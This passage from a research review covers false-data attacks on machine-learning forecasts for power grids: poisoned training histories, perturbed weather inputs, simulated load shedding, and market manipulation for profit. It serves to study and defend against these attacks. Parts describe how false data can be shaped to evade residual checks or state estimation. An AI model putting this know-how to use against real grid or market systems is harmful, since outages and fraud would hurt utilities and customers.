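over the model's weights and the corrections. Because the cost depends on the correction as a share of the residual, explaining away a large error costs about δ whether the record is 200 or 2,000 MW off. The best correction is zero if the residual is smaller than √δ, and r − δ/r if it is larger. The pull of a distant record then works out at δ²/r³, which shrinks very quickly. With √δ set at 30 MW, the false 1,530 MW record in the five-day example would have a pull of about 0.005. Under Huber loss with the same threshold it would be 30, and under squared loss more than 400.

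On New England data without an attack, a two-stage version of SARM had an average MAPE of about 4%, practically the same as linear regression. The researchers then falsified up to 80% of the records and report that SARM made the forecasts substantially more robust. This evidence is weaker than the 2022 tables because the paper is an unfinished draft, with a placeholder for a conclusion, and shows the results under attack only as charts. SARM assumes that some records are true and that false ones are further off than ordinary noise, so a modest change to every record violates both assumptions.

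An attacker with access to the history could do more harm than random corruption does. *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting* describes a search for the most harmful false records for a linear regression. The researchers derived a formula that quickly estimates how the fitted model changes after each round of tampering, without refitting it. They also used the result to attack neural networks. The attack worked on the GEFCom2012 data even though the forecaster screened the history for outliers. According to a review, *Data Poisoning* (2024), the researchers falsified load, temperature or both, and each version did damage. Outside electricity, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) likewise optimised false training data against defended linear and neural regression models. A method's results on random corruption may therefore overstate how well it would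 do against carefully chosen false records.

### Wind forecasts fitted to false records

Zhang, Lin and Wang used the same general design for wind power in *Robustness of Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting against False Data Injection Attacks*, but constructed their false values to pass a common check. The check fits a linear regression to the records and flags those with large residuals. If the false additions are a linear function of the regression's input variables, the fitted coefficients change to account for them and the residuals do not change.

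The researchers compared three models that forecast a single value and three that forecast a range. Among the single-value models, a support vector machine and a neural network were more robust than nonlinear regression. Among the range models, they ranked a nearest-neighbour method first. It finds past hours with similar conditions and uses their output as the range of likely outcomes. None of the six models gave accurate forecasts under very strong corruption. The table gives the average error score of the three range models by the share of output records falsified, with lower scores being better.

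| Method | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 4.83 | 4.94 | 5.19 | 5.62 | 6.12 |
| Quantile neural network | 4.21 | 4.33 | 4.61 | 5.20 | 5.85 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.18 | 4.29 | 4.56 | 5.05 | 5.53 |

The nearest-neighbour method had the lowest error at every level of corruption, but it also had the lowest error on clean data. With all records falsified, its error rose by 1.35, slightly more than the 1.28 for quantile regression, which the researchers ranked last. The ranking is still useful to an operator who expects an attack and should care about the final error, but it is less useful for judging which method resists false data. Nearest neighbours had a clearer advantage when all the models had only six months of training data instead of 18. Its error with all records falsified was 6.5, against 7.7 and 7.8 for the other two methods.

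More training data reduced forecast error even when every record was false. In that case, one single-value model's RMSE fell from 25.2% with six months of data to 20.8% with 18 months, and nearly all of the improvement came from the first four extra months. Zhang, Lin and Wang recommend using more data because, they argue, it dilutes the false records, but here there were no true records to dilute them. A likelier explanation is that random errors average out over more records, though a consistent bias would not.

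### Noise in the inputs of a finished model

Other researchers fit their models to clean data and falsify the inputs only at forecast time, as in an evasion attack, but without optimising the changes. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, did this with a small neural network that predicts the next day's average load from the previous 168 hourly readings. They scaled some readings up or down, or raised them in a ramp. False readings from the most recent days harmed the forecast far more than older ones. Tang and colleagues also point out that most robust forecasting methods deal only with extreme values and may miss better-disguised attacks.

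Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Robustness of Transformer, Long Short-Term Memory, and Light Gradient Boosting Machine Models*, compared three newer kinds of model, a Transformer, an LSTM and LightGBM, on a 50 MW solar plant in Vietnam. A Transformer, the design behind language models, weighs all past time steps against one another. LightGBM combines many decision trees. The researchers added random, always positive noise to the measured sunlight. At its highest level, the noise ranged up to half of the maximum reading. The table gives the RMSE as a percentage of the plant's capacity, over three days in each month.

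| Model | March, no noise | March, 50% noise | June, no noise | June, 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 3.9% | 15.3% | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| LSTM | 2.5% | 3.8% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Transformer | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 6.3% |

Nguyen and Pham gave the LSTM and the Transformer the previous 24 hours of data, including the plant's true output, but gave LightGBM only the current weather readings. They argued that hand-made inputs from the past would give LightGBM an advantage foreign to its design. So only the LSTM and the Transformer had a reliable input. Nguyen and Pham attribute LightGBM's large errors to its lack of an internal memory, but forecasters commonly give tree models past values as extra inputs, and LightGBM might have done much better with them.

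LightGBM's response to the noise was also not excessive. At the highest level, the noise added an average of about a quarter of maximum sunlight. A panel's output is roughly proportional to sunlight, so a model that relied fully on its inputs should have been off by about 25% of capacity. LightGBM's average error in March was 13%.

The comparison between the LSTM and the Transformer is fairer because both had the same inputs, but it doesn't clearly favor the Transformer. In March, the noise harmed the Transformer less. In June, it raised the LSTM's RMSE by slightly less than the Transformer's, and the LSTM had the smaller average error at every noise level.

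### Whether robust methods resist small changes at forecast time

The rankings on corrupted histories do not show that classical models resist small, optimised changes to their inputs. A robust loss affects how a model learns from past records, but an evasion attack begins after the weights are fixed. In the earlier three-hour example, two sets of weights fit the history perfectly, but false temperatures could move one forecast much further than the other. Squared, absolute and Huber loss are all zero for both sets, so none of them can distinguish the two models.

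Support vector regression could prove either robust or vulnerable to attack. It penalises large weights as well as large errors, and smaller weights should make a forecast harder to move. But Luo and colleagues think their standard support vector model overfitted its 289 variables, and overfitting can leave a model with arbitrary weights that an attacker can exploit.

No published study seems to have tested the same set of classical and neural models on both a falsified history and optimised false inputs. Chen and colleagues used their optimised temperatures to attack only neural networks. In the 2021 dissertation on solar forecasting, Tang fed optimised false inputs to a classical model, a LASSO regression, but did not test the same regression on a falsified history.

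The regressions in the demand benchmarks may be hard to attack through the weather feed because of their inputs rather than their loss functions. Each hourly forecast uses only that hour's temperature, so an attacker cannot distort it by combining increases in some hours with decreases in others. A neural network restricted to the same inputs would have much of the same protection. A fair test would therefore give every model the same inputs and fit each to the same clean records before searching for the most harmful temperatures.

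## Simulations of unit commitment, dispatch and reserves under false forecasts

Researchers estimate what a false forecast would do to a grid by running the forecast through the two-stage model. In the model, a simulated operator commits generators based on the forecast and then dispatches them to meet the true demand.

### A forecast that is 1,000 MW too low

Suppose a utility's demand will peak at 9,000 MW tomorrow, and an attacker lowers the forecast to 8,000 MW. The utility holds a reserve of 3% of the forecast, or 240 MW, and commits 8,240 MW, the least capacity its rules allow. At the peak it uses the whole reserve and is still 760 MW short. It has to disconnect customers unless it can start other plants quickly or import power. With an accurate forecast it would have committed 9,270 MW.

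More generally, if the forecast is too low by a share e and the reserve is a share r of the forecast, the committed capacity covers demand as long as

(1 − e) × (1 + r) ≥ 1

A 3% reserve covers a forecast that is up to 2.9% too low. The neural networks in the Swiss demand experiment normally had an average error of about 1.6%, but false temperatures raised it to around 12%. A utility would need a 13.6% reserve to cover a forecast that is 12% too low.

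A utility has to schedule whole plants, so the effect of an attack changes in steps. If every plant has a capacity of 1,700 MW, the utility needs six plants for the accurate forecast and five for the false one. Five plants can supply 8,500 MW, so the shortfall is 500 MW instead of 760 MW. The utility drops the sixth plant only once the forecast falls below about 8,250 MW, so an attack that lowers the forecast by 700 MW doesn't change the schedule, but one that lowers it by 800 MW removes a plant.

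Raising the forecast mostly wastes money. If the attacker raises it to 10,000 MW, the utility starts a seventh plant that it does not need. If the start costs $50,000 and idling costs $5,000 an hour for ten hours, the utility wastes $100,000. If the low forecast leaves customers 500 MW short for one hour, and each megawatt-hour they lose is worth $10,000 to them, the damage is $5 million. The extra plant also raises the combined minimum output of the running plants. If demand falls below that minimum at night, the operator has to turn off wind farms or export power at a loss.

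### Three nested decisions

An attacker who cares about the grid, and not just the forecast, has to anticipate two decisions by the operator. With L for the true demand and u for the list of plants switched on in each hour, the problem is:

- The attacker chooses the input changes δ, within the limit ε, to maximise the final cost Q(u, L).
- The operator, the day before, chooses u to minimise the planned cost of serving the false forecast f(x + δ) plus reserve.
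- The operator, on the day, chooses each plant's output to minimise the actual cost of serving L with the plants in u. That minimum is Q(u, L), and it includes a penalty for each megawatt-hour of load shed.

Mathematicians call this a trilevel problem. Poisoning is a bilevel problem, with two such layers, because the attacker chooses false records and the forecaster then fits a model to them.

The usual way to solve a nested problem is to replace the inner layer with the equations its best solution must satisfy, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. The outer layer then becomes an ordinary optimisation problem with extra constraints. This works when the inner decisions are continuous, such as how much each plant produces. But whether to switch a plant on is a yes-or-no decision, and seven plants over 24 hours require 168 such decisions, which can be combined in about 4 × 10⁵⁰ ways.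 Commercial software can find a good schedule for one forecast without trying every combination, but an attacker would need a new schedule for each false forecast they considered.

Gradients don't help much either. Most small changes in the forecast leave the schedule unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow until a plant suddenly drops out. The forecasting network adds another difficulty. Xu and Teng showed that a small network can be written exactly as linear constraints with binary variables. Those constraints could in principle be added to the attacker's problem, but the damage would still depend on the forecast through the unit commitment problem.

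So researchers use approximations. The simplest is to push the forecast as far as possible in one direction, without considering the grid, and then run the commitment and dispatch programs on the result. For a grid with many local forecasts, Chen and colleagues used a greedy search, which alters one local forecast at a time and keeps the alteration that disturbs the schedule most. *On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting* describes the problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time, and uses proximal gradient descent. Each round of that method takes a step that should increase the damage, then adjusts the result to satisfy the constraints.

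These methods find harmful attacks but not necessarily the worst ones. The greedy search stops as soon as the schedule changes, even if a different alteration would have raised costs more. Each simulation therefore gives a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do within its model of the grid. The figures may still be far too high for a real grid if the model leaves out the operator's ways of recovering.

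### Load shedding with Swiss demand data

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen and colleagues tested their false forecasts of Swiss load on a model with seven generators, a total capacity of 11,900 MW and a 3% reserve. The model had no power lines or imports, and the operator could not start more plants once the day had begun. The attacker could change temperatures by up to 4 degrees Fahrenheit. Under one attack, the simulated operator shed load on 19 of the 70 test days (27%) and broke the plants' ramp limits on 63 (90%). Under the other, it shed load on 22 days (31%) and broke ramp limits on 60 (86%).

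A ramp limit is the most that a plant can raise or lower its output in an hour. Turning plants off reduces the fleet's combined ability to follow demand as well as its total capacity. If each plant can add 200 MW an hour, following a morning rise of 1,100 MW an hour takes six plants, even if five have enough capacity for the peak. This may be why ramp problems were much more common than load shedding. One hour of steeply changing demand is enough to exceed the fleet's ramp limit, but the operator sheds load for lack of capacity only when every plant it has switched on is already at full output.

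These percentages apply only if the attacker falsifies the weather data every day for ten weeks and the operator never becomes suspicious, so they don't measure how likely an attack is to cause a blackout. A utility whose forecasts are normally off by 1.6% would probably start looking for the cause after the first day or two of much larger errors.

The network study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, added power lines and a separate demand forecast for each node, or bus, where customers draw power. Chen and colleagues used the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard test grid, with Swiss load data for 122 days. When the forecasts were accurate, the simulated operator never shed load. In the worst case, the attacker knew the grid's layout and could change the temperature data by up to 5 degrees, and the operator shed load on more than 100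 days. Altering the forecast at just one node caused load shedding on more than 40 days. An attacker who knew nothing about the grid and picked nodes at random also caused frequent shedding, but had to alter the forecasts at more nodes.

One local forecast can have a large effect in the 14-bus system because only 11 of its nodes have customers. In the standard version, the largest of these accounts for about 36% of demand. If the study kept those proportions, a 12% error at that node would change the forecast of total demand by more than 4%, enough to exhaust a 3% reserve. The same error at an average node would change the total by about 1%. A real grid operator may forecast for dozens of areas, each with far less than a third of its load.

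False forecasts can also cause harm because power lines have limited capacity. If the total forecast is right but its distribution across the grid is wrong, the operator may have enough plants running but be unable to get the power to customers. Chen and colleagues simulated this for one day on a larger test grid with 118 nodes. With false forecasts at five and then ten nodes, the operator left off several generators that it would otherwise have run. Some lines carried more than their limit, other generators ran at full capacity, and some customers lost power. At one of the affected nodes, the local generator was off in both versions. One simulated day is enough to show that this can happen on a larger grid, but not to estimate how often.

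Both test grids had a total capacity more than 1.5 times the annual peak, but customers lost power because the model did not allow the operator to start large plants that were idle. The simulations used Swiss demand but did not model Swiss power stations. Switzerland's own fleet would have been much better placed to respond, because more than half of the country's electricity comes from hydropower, much of which can start within minutes, and the country has strong connections to its neighbours.

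### False wind and solar forecasts

The operator commits about as few other plants when a wind forecast is 1,000 MW too high as when a demand forecast is 1,000 MW too low. The dangerous errors are therefore wind and solar forecasts that are too high and demand forecasts that are too low.

*On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting* tested the effect of a false solar forecast on a 30-bus grid. According to the review by Zhang and colleagues, a 10% change in the weather data more than tripled the forecast's average error and caused an average loss of over $700 every ten minutes, or about $4,200 an hour. If the study kept the test grid's standard demand of about 283 MW, the attack added roughly $15 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, a large increase at ordinary wholesale prices.

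The tripled error is less remarkable than it sounds, because a 10% error in sunlight should by itself make a solar power forecast about 10% wrong. If the normal error was 3% or 4% of output, even a sensible model's error would roughly triple. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that the attack would go unnoticed, because weather forecasts are usually public and an operator could compare the altered data with them.

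The companion study by Ruan and colleagues, on attacks coordinated across places and times, used a 39-bus grid and varied both the strength of the attack and the share of wind and solar power. Both studies report severe economic losses and, in extreme cases, the collapse of the power system. A commitment and dispatch model can show that the running plants cannot serve the load, but whether the grid then collapses depends on the next few seconds and minutes, as frequency falls and automatic controls disconnect customers to stop the fall. Because this load shedding is designed to prevent a collapse, a large shortfall in a scheduling model does not establish that the whole system would black out.

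### Attacks that aim at cost instead of error

A smaller forecast error can cost more than a larger one. Two false demand forecasts can also have the same MAPE over a day, say 3%, but require very different reserves. If the forecast is 3% too low in every hour, a 3% reserve covers the shortfall almost exactly. If it is accurate for 21 hours but 24% too low in the three peak hours, no ordinary reserve would be enough. A slightly low forecast can save money, because the operator has to pay for the reserve anyway and can use it to cover the shortfall.

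Kortmann and Cramer similarly found that the harm to their factories, which schedule production around a price forecast, depended less on the size of the change to the input data than on its direction. They argue that attack studies should account for how the scheduling program responds. *Risk-Aware Objective-Based Forecasting in Inertia Management* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) also questions whether a statistically accurate forecast leads to good decisions. *E2E-AT* (Xu, Wang and Teng, 2023) therefore treats the forecasting model and the scheduling program as a single chain and judges its robustness by the final cost.

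The clearest example of an attack designed this way concerns forecasts of inertia. The heavy rotating parts of conventional generators store energy, and this slows the fall in frequency when a power station suddenly fails. Wind turbines and solar panels connect through electronics and usually contribute little or none. For a loss of P megawatts on a 50-hertz grid with E megawatt-seconds of stored energy, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

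50 × P / (2 × E) hertz per second

If a grid has 100,000 megawatt-seconds of inertia and loses 1,000 MW of generation, its frequency initially falls by 0.25 hertz per second. With 80,000 megawatt-seconds, it falls by 0.31 hertz per second, which gives reserves less time to respond. An operator who overestimates inertia may hold too little fast reserve. Underestimating it means paying for plants or services that the grid does not need.

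In *Vulnerability and Impact of Machine Learning-Based Inertia Forecasting*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) designed false data to raise the operating cost of the British power system as much as possible while changing the inertia forecast as little as possible. They falsified the generation and load forecasts that feed the inertia forecast, and considered both false inputs at forecast time and false training data. They report a significant rise in operating cost. According to the review by Zhang and colleagues, changing the inputs by 5% raised the MAPE of the inertia forecast by only 2–3%.

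Thresholds in the schedule probably explain how such a small error can be expensive. If the grid is just above its minimum inertia, a slightly lower forecast can force the operator to run another plant. An operator who watches only the average forecast error would see almost nothing unusual. But this attacker needs to know much more than one who only pushes a forecast down, including what each plant costs and how close the schedule is to its limits.

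NESO, the British system operator, already uses machine learning to forecast inertia in Scotland from demand, wind and solar output, and the inertia of the rotating plants. It also commissioned work on extending the model to England and Wales. Instruments in Scotland let NESO compare the forecast with measurements, but they do not yet cover the rest of Great Britain, so a false forecast would be harder to catch there.

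### Restoring power after an outage

A grid recovering from a blackout has much less slack than one in normal operation. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting*, by Chao, Ma and Zhang, simulates a local network of 123 nodes that splits into four microgrids, each reconnecting its customers in up to four stages. One program plans the stages from the demand forecast, and a second checks whether each stage would work with the true demand.

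The attacker altered the weather inputs to the forecasts for seven nodes. Each forecast used 288 weather values covering 72 hours, and the attack changed only the few that mattered most. Altering four to eight values was enough to make three of the four microgrids fail. The table shows the planned and true load at the stage that failed in a run with eight altered values. It also shows the share of customers' load left without power by the smallest attack that caused a failure.

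| Microgrid | Stage that failed | Planned load | True load | Load not restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | – | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 3,004 kW | 3,013 kW | 21.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 1,469 kW | 1,475 kW | 1.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 2,822 kW | 2,844 kW | 81.0% |

The plans were wrong by less than 1%, but they failed because of how the simulation balances supply and demand. In each microgrid, only one power source can adjust its output, and the others stay at fixed settings. From the second stage on, the simulation also limits how much the adjustable source can change between stages, to protect the frequency. In microgrids 2 and 3, the plan raised this source's output by 10.5 kW before the stage that failed, while the true load required increases of 13.5 and 12.5 kW, respectively. Each adjustable source has a capacity of 1,500 kW, so the restoration appears to have failed because of a difference of 2 or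 3 kW. Microgrid 4 had covered a 21 kW gap in the first stage, when the limit did not yet apply.

The restoration plan would probably have failed even without an attack. Chao and colleagues assume that the forecast is accurate when it is not attacked, but even a good forecaster's ordinary error of 1.5% would be about 43 kW in microgrid 4, twice the gap that left 81% of its load without power. Demand after an outage is also unusually hard to predict, because heaters and refrigerators all switch on together. In the study, the initial surge is between 24% and 133% above normal demand. The simulation therefore shows that a restoration plan without any margin is fragile, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous the attack is. The false forecasts did not change the order in which the plan reconnected customers. Chao and colleagues recommend keeping some adjustable capacity free for the later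 stages and planning explicitly for uncertain demand.

### What happens to reserves

A false forecast can use up reserves even when nobody loses power. In the example with the 9,000 MW peak, suppose the attacker lowers the forecast only to 8,740 MW. The utility commits 9,002 MW and serves all of its customers, but doing so takes nearly all of its reserve. If a 1,000 MW plant then fails, the utility cannot replace the lost output. The simulations by Chen and colleagues include no plant failures, so they count a day like this as harmless and, in this respect, understate the danger.

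If an operator sets its reserve as a share of the forecast, an attacker who lowers the forecast also lowers the reserve, but only slightly. In the example, the drop from 9,000 to 8,000 MW removes 30 MW of reserve. An operator that sizes its reserve by how uncertain the forecast looks could be more exposed. If every weather source seems to predict a windy day, the operator may decide that it needs little reserve, so an attacker who made the forecasts agree could do more harm than one who changed their average. None of the simulations described here tested this.

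A larger reserve would help a great deal against false demand forecasts, but it may not be enough for a grid with a lot of wind power. *Cost Attribution And Risk-Averse Unit Commitment In Power Grids Using Integrated Gradient* (2024) simulated a year of scheduling with ordinary forecasts and no attacker. On three days in March and April 2020, simulated operators with reserves of 10%, 20% and 30% failed to supply between 4,000 and 34,000 megawatt-hours. The study attributes one loss of load mainly to an overestimate of wind output, which reached about 2,000 MW at 9 p.m.

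The study's method kept a reserve of only 5% but relied less on wind and solar power when a forecast error would be especially costly. It lost less than 1,000 megawatt-hours on those days, at a higher production cost. Over the whole year, its least cautious setting lost 1,525 megawatt-hours, about a quarter of the loss with a 30% reserve. The timing of extra capacity therefore matters a lot, and a simulation that assumes a fixed percentage reserve probably overstates the harm that the same false forecast would cause a more careful operator.

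### How the assumptions affect the results

Both of Chen and colleagues' grid studies use a 3% reserve, which is small compared with the errors they simulate. This raises the number of days with load shedding and makes some defences look weaker than they would be in practice. For example, if an operator averaged three vendors' weather forecasts and the attacker controlled one, a 12% error might shrink to about 4%, which a 5% reserve would cover but a 3% reserve would not.

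Both studies also schedule plants directly from the operator's forecast. This overstates the harm from a low forecast in a market like PJM's, which clears on buyers' bids, unless the buyers use the same false weather data.

Other assumptions understate the harm. The simulated attacker can falsify only the day-ahead forecast, and the dispatch program always receives the true demand. An attacker who could also falsify live readings would mislead the operator again when it tried to recover. *Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security* (2025) indicates the possible damage, although it involves no learned forecast. It simulates an attack on a grid's load data and reported solar output just before dispatch. At worst, the cost of dispatch rose by about 18%, from roughly $135,000 to $159,500 an hour, and the operator shed 126 MW. The damage grew with solar production. A model without power lines,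 like the one with seven generators, also understates the harm because it cannot show a shortage in one place and a surplus in another.

The most important assumption is probably that the operator cannot change its schedule. In the 9,000 MW example, a utility with a total capacity of 11,900 MW would have 3,660 MW idle while it was 760 MW short. It would not have to shed any load if it could start about a fifth of the idle capacity in time. Gas turbines and hydropower plants can often start within half an hour, and demand that runs hundreds of megawatts above the forecast all morning would give the operator several hours' warning before an evening peak. Imports would reduce the shortfall further. The attack would then raise the utility's costs, since fast plants are usually expensive to run, but customers might never notice it.

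An old steam plant that needs 12 hours to start cannot help in this way, so a region that depends on slow plants and has weak connections to its neighbours is more like the simulated grids. Researchers could easily measure the effect of this assumption by running the same false forecasts through the same grid twice, letting the operator update the forecast and start fast plants in only one of the runs. The difference in load shedding would show how much of the reported harm comes from not allowing the operator to respond.

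## Market studies of manipulation for profit

A generator or trader could want to falsify a forecast for profit, without wanting to harm the grid. A false forecast can force a utility to buy expensive power at short notice, and the attacker could be the one selling it.

### How a false forecast could pay

Suppose a trader with no customers buys 100 MW for one hour in the day-ahead auction at $40 per megawatt-hour and sells it back at the real-time price. The trader earns 100 × (90 − 40) = $5,000 if that price is $90, but loses $1,000 if it is $30. Honest traders base such bets on their own view of the weather and demand. A trader who had secretly lowered other people's demand forecasts would have a better reason to expect the high price.

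*Data-Driven Detection of Financially Motivated Cyber Attacks in the Energy Market* (Alsharif, 2026) lists the participants who might gain from manipulating prices. A generator wants a higher price where it sells, and a large buyer wants a lower one where it buys. A financial trader wants a wide gap between its buying and selling prices. The holder of a financial transmission right, which pays the price difference between two places on the grid, wants that difference to grow. Such differences arise when a power line reaches its limit. A 100 MW right pays $1,000 in an hour when the difference is $10 per MWh. A factory's competitor might also gain by misleading the factory about when electricity will be cheap.

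### Whether the forecast would move the price

The trader's $5,000 depends on a $50 gap between the two prices. In a market like PJM's, a false demand forecast can cause that gap only if it changes buyers' bids, not just the operator's own forecast.

The attacker also needs other traders to miss the opportunity. Anyone who trusts a different weather source can see that day-ahead power looks cheap and buy some. Their purchases narrow the gap between day-ahead and real-time prices by raising the day-ahead price and leading the auction to commit more plants, which lowers the real-time price. The attacker's own purchase has the same effect on a smaller scale.

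Finally, the missing power has to be expensive. If plants can supply it at $42 per megawatt-hour, the trader earns $200 instead of $5,000. PJM may start enough of these plants overnight if its later commitment run uses an accurate forecast.

An attacker who can falsify only the operator's forecast might do better by raising it. The later run would then start unneeded plants, and their minimum output would tend to lower the real-time price. A trader who had sold 100 MW day-ahead at $40 and bought it back at $32 would earn $800. This trade doesn't require buyers to make a mistake, but the price gap would usually be smaller, because a surplus lowers prices much less than a shortage raises them.

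### Models of profit from false demand forecasts

Barreto and Koutsoukos (2019), in *Design of Load Forecast Systems Resilient Against Cyber-Attacks*, modelled a generator that falsifies the meter readings behind a utility's demand forecast. The utility buys its forecast demand day-ahead and the rest in real time. If the attack lowers the forecast by δ megawatt-hours, the generators' extra income is

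gain = δ × (real-time price − day-ahead price)

The model assumes that the attack does not change prices, so the generators profit from an existing gap between the auction price and the real-time price. Suppose the utility's customers will use 1,000 megawatt-hours and a false forecast leads it to buy only 950 in the auction. If the auction price is $40 per megawatt-hour and the real-time price is $90, the utility pays $38,000 in the auction and $4,500 for the remaining 50 megawatt-hours, which is $2,500 more than with an accurate forecast. But lower demand in the auction should also lower the auction price. If that price falls by just $3, the utility pays $39,650 in total, and the generators earn $350 less than without the attack. A shortage could also push the real-time price above $90, so whether the generators gain or lose depends on how strongly each price responds.

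The formula also treats all generators as one. An attacker that makes a tenth of the sales might receive a tenth of the gain while taking all of the legal risk. The formula further assumes that generating costs depend only on total output, so power from a plant started at short notice costs no more than planned power.

Barreto and Koutsoukos tested the attack on a simulated neighbourhood of 109 homes and businesses. A neural network forecast the next hour's demand from the previous 24 hours of readings from 109 power meters and one thermometer. The attacker knew the neural network and added the same error to every meter it controlled. It repeated the pattern daily because each false reading stayed in the forecaster's history for 24 hours. The test measured forecast errors, not profits. The one-hour forecast also did not suit the market model, because a buyer in PJM's day-ahead auction needs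 forecasts 13 to 37 hours ahead.

The proposed defence splits the meters among several smaller models. When each model forecast only its own customers' demand and the utility added up the results, the attack had less effect, but forecasts were less accurate when there was no attack. When each model instead used its share of the meters to predict the whole neighbourhood's demand, the attack did more damage than it did to a single model.

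In *Financially Motivated FDI on SCED in Real-Time Electricity Markets*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied the forecast that an operator uses to dispatch plants 10 to 15 minutes ahead. Their attacker owns a generator and falsifies load readings so that the operator schedules more output from it. Suppose the plant should produce 200 MW and the false forecast raises its schedule to 220 MW. Real demand has not changed, so the plant still produces 200 MW, but the owner falsifies its output reading to show 220 MW. At $40 per megawatt-hour, the owner collects an extra $800 an hour for the 20 MW it never generated.

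The attacker can make this profit without a gap between two prices, but only if the operator pays according to the falsified schedule and readings. An accurate billing meter outside the attacker's control would therefore expose the fraud. The attacker also has to falsify other generator and power-line readings, because operators run state estimation, a program that estimates the condition of the grid from many meters and flags readings that don't fit.

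Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the dispatch program's costs and limits, the current readings and the forecasting method. They also assume that several corrupt owners would act as one and that honest generators follow the operator's instructions. To represent the need for stealth, the model limits how far each load reading can move and how many meters the attacker can alter. It also holds prices fixed, on the grounds that they change only when a different set of lines reaches its limits. Simulations on 14-bus and 30-bus test grids showed that the attack was feasible under these assumptions. Liu and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of meters an operator would have to protect to make the attack unprofitable.

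Little of the research on market manipulation deals with forecasts. *Energy Market Manipulation via False-Data Injection Attacks* (Alsharif, Anagnostopoulos and Marnerides, 2025) reviews attacks on the prices that markets calculate for each location on the grid. It finds that researchers have studied the financial effects of these attacks much less than the operational ones. In her thesis, Alsharif reports that about 80% of the attack models she reviewed target state estimation, for instance by making a power line look full, and she calls for more work on false generation and load data. Researchers have also worked more on designing attacks than on detecting them. An attacker with incomplete knowledge of the grid must give up some profit to stay hidden, and some attack designs keep the manipulated prices within their usual patterns.

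Other models let participants act against one another more directly. *Attacks on Electricity Markets* (Barreto and Koutsoukos) models an attacker who alters rivals' bids, seeking to profit without damaging the grid. *Adversarial attacks in demand-side electricity markets* (Melendez and Matamala-Aguayo, 2025) examines participants who make undetectable changes to a market's input data. In their simulations, small local grids could artificially lower their consumption by up to 12% without triggering an alarm, and by more under some of the monitoring strategies an operator might choose.

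### Misleading factories about prices

Kortmann and Cramer measured how much an attack on a price forecast would cost factories that shift their production to cheap hours. They trained their network on German prices from 2023 and 2024, holding out November 2024 for the main tests. The simulated factories planned each day's production from the forecast and then paid the true day-ahead price. The attacker knew the network's parameters and altered its inputs, which were forecasts of load, wind and solar power.

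Kortmann and Cramer express the perturbation limit in units of roughly one standard deviation of each input. After plotting the altered data, they judged that a person might overlook changes of up to 0.1 units but would easily notice larger ones.

The first plant studied was a generic 1 MW plant that could store three hours of its output. With 5% spare capacity, flexible operation cut its electricity costs by 3.2% compared with running at a constant rate. With 50% spare capacity, it cut them by 8.3%. Attacks within the 0.1 limit left about 90% of these savings. More flexible plants had larger savings to lose, but they lost about the same share of them, at least for changes of up to 0.25.

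The researchers then simulated four kinds of electrolysis plant. The table shows the plants' savings in November 2024 and how much a targeted attack, designed to make expensive hours look cheap, added to their costs. The percentages are shares of the savings.

| Plant | Savings without attack | Added cost, limit 0.1 | Added cost, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, 15 MW | €81,000 | €2,900 (4%) | €60,400 (75%) |
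| Chlorine, 2.3 MW | €9,000 | €600 (7%) | €8,000 (89%) |
| Aluminium, 90 MW | €305,000 | €16,800 (6%) | €401,500 (132%) |
| Hydrogen, 100 MW | €896,000 | €40,900 (5%) | €785,500 (88%) |

Only the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices and run at a constant rate, and only when the changes were large enough to be obvious. A competitor would have little reason to try the smaller attack, which would raise the plant's monthly electricity bill of about €7.1 million by 0.2%, with none of that money going directly to the attacker. The study did not model an attacker's profit.

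### Why a larger forecast error can do less harm

Kortmann and Cramer also ran an untargeted attack. It changed the price forecast two to three times as much as the targeted attack, but cost the factories much less. Even with the limit at 0.5, the generic plants kept more than 70% of their savings, whereas the targeted attack could eliminate those savings.

For example, a factory that needs 100 megawatt-hours might be able to buy them all in either of two hours. If the true price is €40 per megawatt-hour in the first hour and €60 in the second, a factory with an accurate forecast buys in the first hour and pays €4,000.

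- An attack raises both forecast prices by €50, to €90 and €110. The average error is €50, but the first hour still looks cheaper, so the factory still pays €4,000.
- An attack raises the first price by €11 and lowers the second by €11, to €51 and €49. The average error is only €11, but the factory switches to the second hour and pays €6,000.

If the second attack had moved each price by only €9, the factory would have stayed with the first hour and lost nothing. The same reasoning works for any number of hours. With pₜ for the forecast price in hour t, qₜ for the energy bought and c for an error added to every price,

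Σ (pₜ + c) × qₜ = Σ pₜ × qₜ + c × Σ qₜ

The factory has to make a fixed amount of product each day, so if its efficiency is constant, Σ qₜ is the same for every schedule. The error c then adds the same amount to the expected cost of every schedule, and the cheapest schedule stays the cheapest. The untargeted attack tended to shift the whole day's prices up or down, whereas the targeted attack changed their ranking.

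The harm an attack does depends on the decision the forecast serves. A plant that could skip production for the day might do so if every hour looked too expensive. An error of €50 in every hour would also matter greatly to a trader deciding whether to buy day-ahead or wait for the real-time price. A ranking of attacks by their harm to factories therefore may not hold for traders, and a ranking by forecast error may not hold for either.

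The results also varied by season. Kortmann and Cramer retrained the network for each month of 2024 and attacked a plant with 50% spare capacity. In summer, flexible operation saved more money and was still worthwhile with the limit at 0.5. In winter, an attack of that size reduced the savings to around zero. Plentiful solar power gives summer prices a strong daily pattern, which the targeted attack could not easily reverse.

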